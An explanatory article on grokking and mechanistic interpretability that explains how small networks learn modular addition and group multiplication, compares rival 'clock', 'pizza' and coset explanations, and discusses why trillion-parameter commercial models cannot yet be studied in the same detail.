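# Can large commercial neural networks be studied in the same detail as the small networks used in grokking experiments?

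## Grokking, and what a detailed study of a network requires

Researchers sometimes observe a pattern called grokking when they train a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on other examples only much later, often abruptly. The best-known cases come from very small networks that learn one narrow task, such as adding two numbers on a clock face. Because these networks are so small, researchers have worked out how several of them arrive at their answers by studying their internal numbers.

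Nobody has analyzed a large commercial network, the kind that companies sell as a chatbot or a coding assistant, in as much detail as the small grokking networks. Size is the most obvious reason, since a commercial network usually has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more. The grokking experiments also gave researchers several other advantages, which are easy to overlook because they take almost no effort to get on a small arithmetic task.

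### Networks, training and generalization

A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical operations. It takes in numbers that stand for words or symbols, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. Its parameters, also called weights, describe the connections in the network and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. A researcher with a copy of the network can read out all of these numbers, a degree of access that any neuroscientist would envy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. But a list of numbers is not an explanation, and by itself it is little help in predicting how the network will respond to a new input.

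Most language models are transformers, a type of network suited to sequences. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol) into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Finally, the network scores every possible next token.

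Training sets the network's parameters, starting from random values. An algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the correct answer, then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely. It repeats this thousands of times for a small network and trillions of times for a large language model. Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero and matters a good deal for grokking.

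Researchers check whether a network has learned a rule or just a list of answers by training it on some of the examples, the training data, and measuring its accuracy on the rest, the test data. A network has generalized if it does well on both, and has memorized the training data, or "overfit", if it does well only on that.

The difference between memorizing and learning a rule can be visible in the weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were a distraction. The network first learned the right answers for a fixed set of 1,200 training strings, while its test accuracy stayed at chance and it had large weights on digits all along the string. Then test accuracy rose sharply, and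 by the end the weights on the distracting digits had shrunk to almost nothing. A network needs those digits only if it is memorizing, because they help it tell one training string from another.

### The discovery

In the original example, published in January 2022 as *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1. The researchers presented each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input marked 5 as the neighbor of 6. They trained the network on a random part of the table and had it fill in the rest. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings.

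In the most dramatic run, the network was trained on half of a division table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The team named the effect "grokking", after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something thoroughly.

The team discovered grokking by accident, though accounts of the accident differ a little. Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in September 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a run. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* retells this story. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some addition experiments running for days when they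 had meant to run them for hours. Researchers would normally have stopped much earlier, because they do not expect a network that has overfit to get much better on new data.

The long delay depends on the settings. Training on 25 to 30% of the table for a task of combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With more of the table available, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalized within the step limit, even with 95% of the table. For the million-step run, the team had switched weight decay off to show how late generalization can come. Pearce and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on weight decay. With too little, their networks only memorized; with more, they memorized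 and then generalized; with more still, they generalized straight away; and with too much, they learned nothing.

### Six things the grokking researcher has

For people who wanted to explain how a network works internally, the delay in generalization was probably less important than the conditions grokking experiments offered for studying one. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed its internals and found that it adds by using rotations around a circle. Based on its published dimensions, the network has about 227,000 parameters.

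The researchers could list every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained the network on about 30% of the pairs, some 3,830, and tested it on all the others. When they stated that a neuron's activation rises and falls in a regular wave as the inputs change, they could check this on every pair.

They had trained the network themselves, so they also had its weights, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They needed the checkpoints to tell that the method for adding had formed well before test accuracy jumped, because the final weights show only the result of training.

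A single graphics processor (GPU) can reproduce a grokking experiment quickly, so researchers can repeat it with different random starting values to check whether a result is a fluke. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the task with the 1s and 0s, nine for each combination of settings. They compare such networks to fruit flies, whose brains are small enough for neuroscientists to map connection by connection.

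Researchers also know the correct rule in advance. They can check each of the network's answers (60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17), and because they know the task is circular, they can look for circles in the network. They still have to work out how the network does the addition, since there are many ways to add. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that finding the method their network uses took a lot of manual effort.

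Finally, the researchers could test their explanation with ablations, which remove part of what a network computes to see how the output changes. If an explanation is right, removing the parts it relies on should ruin the answers, and removing other parts should do little harm. The explanation of the addition network passed this test, which the researchers could run over the whole table.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example of a large commercial network, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has published both its weights and a long technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Other large models are comparable, and these numbers are growing. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. A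 year later, Kimi (2026) announced a successor, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In November 2026 Moonshot AI, the company behind both, released the weights of K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

| What the researcher needs | Addition network of Nanda and colleagues | Large model in *DeepSeek-V4* |
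|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 12,769 pairs, about 30% of them for training | No usable list: about 128,000 different tokens, inputs of up to 1 million tokens |
| The weights | About 227,000 | 1.6 trillion, public (many commercial models keep theirs private) |
| A checkpoint for any step | Available; cheap to save more | Finished models; developers seldom publish the stages in between |
| Cheap repeat runs | Yes, on one GPU | No: each run takes 33 trillion tokens |
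| A known correct rule | a + b modulo 113 | None for text in general |
| A way to test the explanation | Ablation, over every input | Ablation, over a sample of inputs |

Some of these gaps are too large to show in a table. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token inputs, over a million times as many as the 12,769 pairs, and the number of possible full-length inputs has more than five million digits. Almost all of them are gibberish, but nobody can list the sensible ones either.

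The gap is just as wide in the computation needed to repeat a training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about 10²⁵ operations and the addition network about 6 × 10¹⁴, so one run of the large model uses as much arithmetic as 15 billion runs of the small one. A smaller language model needs less computation, but still far more than the addition network. The smallest member of the open-source family in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has only about 1 billion parameters, yet its developers pre-trained it on 5 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token.

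The two columns look most alike on ablation, but this is a bit misleading. Quanta Magazine describes language models that contain several independent clusters of components doing the same thing, and others in which the remaining components take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off. So a part may have been doing something even if ablating it has no effect.

The lack of a known rule may be the hardest problem to overcome. A large model's answer to 17 × 23 is right or wrong, but a paragraph has many acceptable continuations, and no one can write down what a perfect language model would compute and then look for that computation in the network. Researchers can regain some of the six advantages by studying a narrow task inside the large model, such as multiplication, but the resulting explanation covers only that task.

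### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether grokking research "scales" may be asking whether large networks grok, whether anyone can explain a large network as fully as a small one, or whether findings from small networks hold in large ones. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether large networks grok is a question about how they change during training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022) gave early evidence that grokking is not confined to arithmetic. It reports a weaker form of the effect for images of handwritten digits, film reviews and data on molecules, in a slightly non-standard set-up. Pearce and colleagues raised the possibility that the largest models grok many things at different speeds during training. This is awkward to check in pre-training, because a language model is trained on most of its text only about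 once.

A full explanation describes the finished network and does not depend on grokking. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough of the addition table, the delay disappeared, and their analysis gave broadly the same results across different amounts of training data. A trillion-parameter model would still have a trillion parameters to explain even if it did grok. The same researchers point out that larger models use more and larger circuits (sets of parts that together carry out one behavior), and that scaling up the analysis seems to require automating it.

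The question of whether lessons from small networks transfer to large ones is more modest, and perhaps more useful. Even if no one ever explains a large network completely, some lesson from small ones might still hold there, for example that a sudden jump in accuracy can hide a gradual change in the weights. Pearce and colleagues propose training a simpler model, using it to explain some inscrutable part of a larger one, and repeating the process. The risk, as MIT Technology Review notes, is that many of the strange behaviors come from the complexity that the small models leave out.

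Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has reason to take that risk seriously. In 2018 he and his colleagues found that as certain models grow, their error falls, rises and then falls again, and they had a theory that seemed to explain the basics. After models appeared that could work in a hundred languages, Belkin said of the theory that "we understand nothing at all".

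Belkin called the discovery of grokking exciting, but also told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the tasks that today's networks perform, and that working out a network's solution to it might not be enough to understand the general principles behind generalization. Belkin supported studying individual cases but said researchers must also look at the bigger picture. One doubt is that researchers have explained only one small task out of an enormous number, a gap that more work, or automated work, could in principle reduce. The other is that even explaining the separate mechanisms behind a thousand tasks would not necessarily explain why networks generalize.

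## How a grokking network is taken apart, step by step

Neel Nanda did most of the analysis of the addition network that he and his colleagues studied. He said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the explanation.

### The network

The network takes three tokens as input, a, b and an equals sign, and the researchers read its answer at the equals sign. The embedding turns each token into 128 numbers. Four attention heads, units that work side by side with separate weights, then carry information from a and b to the equals sign. The feed-forward part has 512 neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network turns these outputs into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and picks the answer with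 the highest logit.

Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with strong weight decay and one weight update per epoch. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The researchers left out some standard parts of a transformer, such as layer normalization, which rescales the activations between steps. They could do this because they built the network themselves and it only had to add.

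### Adding by rotation

The evidence is easier to follow once you know the algorithm the network learned. It works like moving the hand of a clock with 113 marks. To add a and b, the hand turns forward by a marks and then by b more. A full turn is 113 marks, so the hand's final position gives the sum modulo 113. To score a candidate answer c, the hand turns back by c marks, and the score is the cosine of its angle from the start. The cosine is 1 if the hand is back at the start and smaller anywhere else.

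For 100 + 50, the hand moves 150 marks, which is one full circle and 37 marks more. Turning it back by 37 brings it exactly to the start, so 37 scores 1. Turning it back by 38 leaves it one mark off, so 38 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985.

The right answer has the highest score, but only by 0.0015. Training rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability, not just for ranking it first. An exponential formula called softmax turns the differences between logits into probabilities. To make 37 a thousand times as probable as 38, the network would have to multiply these scores by about 4,500. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

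The trained network avoids the problem by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On a clock with frequency k, the hand moves k marks each time the number increases by 1, so the number a corresponds to the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113.

### Finding the frequencies

Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, had noticed early on that values inside the network rise and fall periodically as the input numbers increase. The standard tool for such patterns is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Each list has 113 values, one per input number, and the waves are a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies. The transform loses no information because it describes the same list in different coordinates.

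The researchers applied the transform to the embedding. If the embedding had no periodic structure, all 56 frequencies would be about equally strong. In the trained network, only six had any real strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five, which the researchers call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Even a small network can use trigonometric functions without having learned trigonometry in general. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the first write-up of the work, points out that the embedding is a lookup table. It only has to store each wave's value at 113 points, which is no harder than storing any other 113 values.

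The result is so clean partly because weight decay had shrunk nearly everything the network was not using. Researchers also knew that the task is circular, so it was natural to look for waves.

### Multiplying the waves

At this point the network has waves in a and waves in b, and it needs waves in a + b. Two school identities connect them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

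A network can do the additions and subtractions easily, but the products are hard because both factors depend on the input, while most of a network's operations multiply an activation by a fixed weight.

Attention is one way to multiply waves, because an attention head multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight that depends on the input. In each of the four heads, the attention weights follow waves of a single key frequency. A short formula in sines and cosines reproduces between 97.9% and 99.1% of their variance across inputs. Two of the heads multiply waves of the same frequency together, which yields the products for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, so together they only amplify all five frequencies and pass them on. The researchers suspect that this amplification results from weight decay, which keeps the embedding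 small.

The neurons form products in a way that surprised Nanda. A neuron cuts off negative values, and cutting off part of a sum of two waves happens to create a product. Nanda and Lieberum give the example of 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb). Setting its negative values to zero gives roughly

0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb),

and the last term is a product of the kind the identities need.

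To check that the neurons behave like this, the researchers fitted a formula to each one. The formula has nine terms, all at one frequency: a constant, the sine and cosine of a, the sine and cosine of b, and the four products of an a term and a b term. It explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and fit the other 79 less well. The 433 neurons fall into groups by frequency. For example, 44 of them are at frequency 14.

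The fit used each neuron's activations on all 113 × 113 possible inputs. A fit to only a sample might have missed quite different behavior on the remaining inputs.

### Reading off the answer

The last matrix in the network turns 512 activations into 113 logits. Such a matrix could use up to 113 independent patterns among the neurons, but this one uses about ten, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's magnitude.

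If the explanation is right, the neurons' activations should add up to a wave in a + b along each of these ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients come very close to this. In each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

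Bringing in the candidate answer c takes one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This one is easy for the network. Each output has its own fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that it can store as weights. Adding up the frequencies gives the rule for the whole network:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the strength of each wave.

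In the example of 100 + 50, the wrong answers that score closest to 37 at frequency 14 are 29 and 45, which are each eight away. (Eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one short of a full circle.) They score 0.998 at that frequency, so frequency 14 alone would separate them from 37 no better than the single clock did. But at frequency 35 they score −0.990. All five waves peak together only at 37. If the waves count equally, 37 scores 5 and the next-highest candidates, 21 and 53, score about 2.6. To make 37 a thousand times as probable as either of them, the network has to multiply the scores by about 3, compared with 4,500 for a single clock.

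The rule has five adjustable coefficients. The researchers fitted them to all the logits the network can produce, about 1.4 million numbers, and the rule explained 95% of the variance.

This step was short because the network only does addition. The researchers never had to separate the weights in the output matrix that perform addition from weights that do something else.

### Testing the explanation

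A formula can fit a pattern in a network's activations that later parts of the network don't use. To check whether the network used the pattern, the researchers ran ablations and measured the effect on the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the probability the network assigns to the right answer falls. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
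|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output matrix reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last row shows that removing ten of the 512 directions makes the network do worse than random guessing, while removing the other 502 does no harm. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not.

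Several of these removals made the network better, probably because some memorized answers remained in it. Nanda and Lieberum note that even the finished network has a lower loss on its training pairs than on other pairs. An ablation that keeps only the rotation method removes those memorized answers. The improvements were tiny in absolute terms because the network already answered almost everything correctly.

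These ablations depend on the full list of inputs even more than the fitted formulas do. The researchers ran all 12,769 pairs through the network, put the results in one large table, and removed wave patterns from all of it at once. Nanda told AXRP that this was "a kind of weird thing to do" and that people could reasonably object to it. Without a complete table, researchers would have to approximate the procedure or replace it.

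The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting values and found that all of them used the same method, with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied (one network used 40, 44 and 53), so the method seems typical of this set-up, while the details depend on the starting values. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss of these networks to between 6.5 and 11.

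They then varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. Every network that had weight decay and learned the task used some version of the rotation method. The rule for the logits explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in nearly all of these networks. In one, trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64%, although that network was as accurate as the others. Evidently, a network can use the rotation method even when the rule leaves much of its output unexplained.

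Pearce and colleagues found a similar solution in a much smaller network with 24 neurons and no attention, which added modulo 67 using the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. Networks can learn to add in other ways, so each new network needs its own analysis.

Repeat runs like these take little computing time. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public rerun with the same modulus, share of training data and number of epochs, took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. It takes roughly three hours on an ordinary processor.

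### Following the method through training

Once the researchers knew the network's final method, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures for this.

Restricted loss measures how well a checkpoint would do using only the rotation method. The researchers remove everything from the checkpoint's logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, then compute the loss from what remains.

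Excluded loss measures how well the checkpoint would do without the rotation method. The researchers delete only the waves at the key frequencies, then compute the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers should survive this, because nothing ties them to those few waves among thousands of possible patterns. Nanda conceded on AXRP that this is not entirely obvious, since memorization might happen to use the same waves, but he thought it was probably fine in practice.

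With these measures, training divides into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Total size of the weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |

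During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is getting its training pairs right without the key frequencies.

Training and test loss barely change during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but excluded loss rises throughout. The network still answers its training pairs correctly, and it relies more and more on the rotation method to do so.

The method does not yet help on new pairs, because the logits for an unseen pair combine a correct contribution from the rotation method with a large, arbitrary one from the memorizing part of the network. Training did not correct the arbitrary contribution, since the loss was computed only on the training pairs. Test loss during this phase is therefore worse than random guessing would give. Nanda told AXRP that "the correct solution was there all along", but the right answer gets the highest logit only after weight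 decay has removed enough of the memorized material.

Weight decay also seems to drive the earlier change. The rotation method gives equally good answers with smaller weights, so weight decay steadily pushes the network toward it. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked. Nanda and Lieberum found that a network with a hundredth of the usual weight decay did grok, but took 60 times as long.

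In the network that Pearce and colleagues trained on strings of 1s and 0s, most weights also changed smoothly. The sharp improvement came when weight decay removed the last weights on the distracting digits.

This gradual progress was uneven, however. The rotation method had developed substantially before test accuracy rose, but restricted loss began falling faster around the time grokking began, and Nanda and Lieberum describe a rapid improvement in the method itself between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000.

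Nanda told AXRP that the study had not rigorously explained why the end is so abrupt. One possibility is a snowball effect, in which the memorized answers become less useful as the rotation method improves, so weight decay starts to remove them, and each removal makes the rest even less useful. Quirks of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may also contribute.

These measures have a serious limitation for predicting new abilities. The researchers could define them only after understanding the finished network, and the measures had no known threshold at which test accuracy would jump. Nanda tried a rough extrapolation from epoch 8,000 that predicted grokking at about epoch 11,000, and it happened at about 10,500. But the extrapolation worked only if the calculation used data from the whole run, including the part it was meant to predict.

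More recent work still depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and that they have demonstrated this most completely in grokking. The procedure requires checkpoints from throughout training and a mechanism that someone has already explained, and researchers had both for the addition network.

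### "Unusually easy"

In a review added later to Nanda and Lieberum's write-up, Nanda called interpretability "unusually easy" here because the network was small and the task was clean arithmetic. Nanda thought the work was mainly valuable for proving that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network at all. Nanda considered the techniques "super specific to modular addition" and of little use on real models, but had some hope that language models might do addition in a related way.

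The network also had far more parameters than its task required. Nanda and Lieberum found many neurons doing roughly the same thing, which did no harm because the network had nothing else to learn. A language model can always use spare parameters to predict text slightly better, so training favors using them more efficiently, which may make the model's parts harder to tell apart.

Even in this small network, the researchers do not know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons do not use, or the purpose of a group of neurons that are active on every input. They also did not work out how the network first memorizes its training pairs, so they explained its final method much better than its early one.

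Nanda's review also warns that people tend to underestimate how much harder real models are to study. It compares the addition network with a language model that also has only one layer.

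## How complete the explanations of small networks are

The rule that Nanda and colleagues found explains 95% of the variance in one addition network's logits. This doesn't show whether other networks add the same way, or whether another explanation would fit the same evidence. Both proved to be problems in networks no larger than that one.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers to add modulo 59. They called the rotation method the "clock" and found that some networks used another method, which they called the "pizza".

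Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying waves. The pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which requires only addition. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies toward the 3, which is half their sum. The point halfway between 1 and 5 also lies toward the 3, but closer to the center, and the point halfway between 7 and 11 lies toward the 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and the halfway point of every such pair lies on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line through the center, and these lines divide the disc into slices.

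The network still has to give the same answer for a point toward the 3 as for one toward the 9. Absolute values do this, because they ignore the difference between a direction and its opposite. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so a network can double an angle without multiplying one input by the other. Neurons that cut off negative values can easily build absolute values. At each frequency, the score for a candidate answer c is then about

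|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, which is the pizza's weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

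This network had constant attention, meaning its heads drew equally on both numbers whatever the input, so they could not multiply. The researchers isolated each of its three main circles and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Evidently, a formula for the wrong method can seem quite accurate when there is no better one to compare it with.

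Networks with ordinary attention mostly used the clock method. As the researchers moved attention from constant toward ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once, on different circles.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two, three or four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Quanta Magazine reported that about 40% of the algorithms the team found were varieties of the clock or the pizza, and that the team could not decipher the rest. These shares depend on the mix of networks, many of which had deliberately weakened attention,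 and on how strictly one defines a circle. Still, the team could not explain how most of these networks added, even though all of them were tiny and added perfectly.

### Attempts to unify the solutions

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that the variety is mostly on the surface.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so the networks use looser conditions than exact remainders. Each neuron is active when the answer belongs to a set of numbers that lie close together on the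 circle for that neuron's frequency. Different frequencies put different numbers close together, and only the right answer meets all the conditions.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this over a wide range of moduli for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They also extended the account to networks with up to four layers. In their view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm, much as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

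Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the values of all the neurons that share a frequency, just before negative values are set to zero. These values should form a circle if the network has already added the angles at that point. In the clock networks they formed a filled disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. These networks included one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

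The disagreement is partly about which measurements to use. Zhong and colleagues relied on the networks' outputs and how these respond to small changes in the embeddings, whereas the later team examined the inputs to the neurons. Both sets of measurements can be correct. The two accounts agree on the circles and the final wave in a + b − c, but how the network gets from one to the other remains an open question. The later argument also assumes that each neuron's input is close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. The team checked this on many networks, but it is still an approximation.

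If the abstract algorithm is as universal as McCracken and colleagues believe, it should also cover many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not decipher. But researchers were still revising the middle of the explanation when the second paper appeared in December 2025, almost three years after the analysis of the original addition network.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers who studied group multiplication disagreed more directly, because both sides used the same task and the same kind of network. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another operation in the set. For example, there are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of those 120. The network receives one of only 14,400 possible pairs of reorderings and has to output the result of combining them.

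In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network uses matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Such an assignment is called a representation, and each group has a limited number of basic ones. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case.

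Several kinds of evidence supported the researchers' account of their main network. Two of the basic representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 dimensions, exactly the number these two representations require. The researchers also reported finding the product matrices in the neurons' activations. When they kept only the part of the logits that their account predicted, the loss fell by 70%.

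Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that, before the cut-off, most neurons took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a family of reorderings called a coset, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. A neuron adds one number for the left input and one for the right. The sum is zero if the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset and nonzero otherwise. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

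Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and more than 99% of the neurons showed this grouping to some degree. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also showed that most of the earlier evidence fits their account. A neuron that responds to cosets will necessarily appear to favor certain representations. The logits will also match the predictions of the matrix account, because the network in effect counts how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right one.

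To distinguish between the two accounts, they changed the network in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. Flipping the sign of either the left or the right input to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%, because the two numbers still cancel. They also replaced the neurons' cut-off, which discards negative values, with an absolute value. If a neuron distinguishes zero from everything else, it should work better when it keeps the information in negative values. The loss did fall, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

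These results are weaker evidence for the coset account than they first appeared. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the tests on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results still seemed to favor that account. They conclude that an intervention that contradicts an explanation is strong evidence against it, but one that agrees with an explanation is weaker evidence for it.

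Wu and colleagues found a structure that both sides had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, or arrows in a space of several dimensions, and the matrix for each reordering only rearranges these arrows among themselves. With four objects, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. They proved that a neuron's weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Each side had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer.

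The new account also explained a puzzling earlier result. Networks learn one basic representation much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. The common one needs at least 5 arrows and the rare one at least 10. Because a network needs a neuron for every pair of arrows, the common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

The dispute arose even though the researchers had every advantage that a small network offers, and in both earlier studies ablations supported the explanation.

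### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test than intervention to judge between the accounts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that anyone who understands a network should be able to use that understanding to prove the network is accurate with less work than trying every input.

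Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof takes less computation and gives a lower bound on accuracy, such as "at least 95% of the answers are right". A good explanation should allow a short proof with a bound close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is poor, whoever writes the proof has to make up for what it leaves out by checking more cases or assuming the worst.

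For the group networks, the proof begins with an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. The program calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others in this network. Because the explanation implies that the ideal network treats all pairs of inputs alike, running it on one pair is enough. The program then calculates, for each pair, the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If that difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right for that pair.

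Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on five objects, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input (0.75 seconds against 2.2). The proof they built from the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network.

The coset explanation could still be true even with a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the process.

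For about half the networks, Wu and colleagues' own explanation also gave a bound of 0%. They examined these networks and found that many did depart from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows, and in others a vector varied between neurons when it should have been the same for all of them. They therefore claim to understand only about half the networks they trained. They noticed the gap only because the proofs failed, since all the networks fit both older descriptions.

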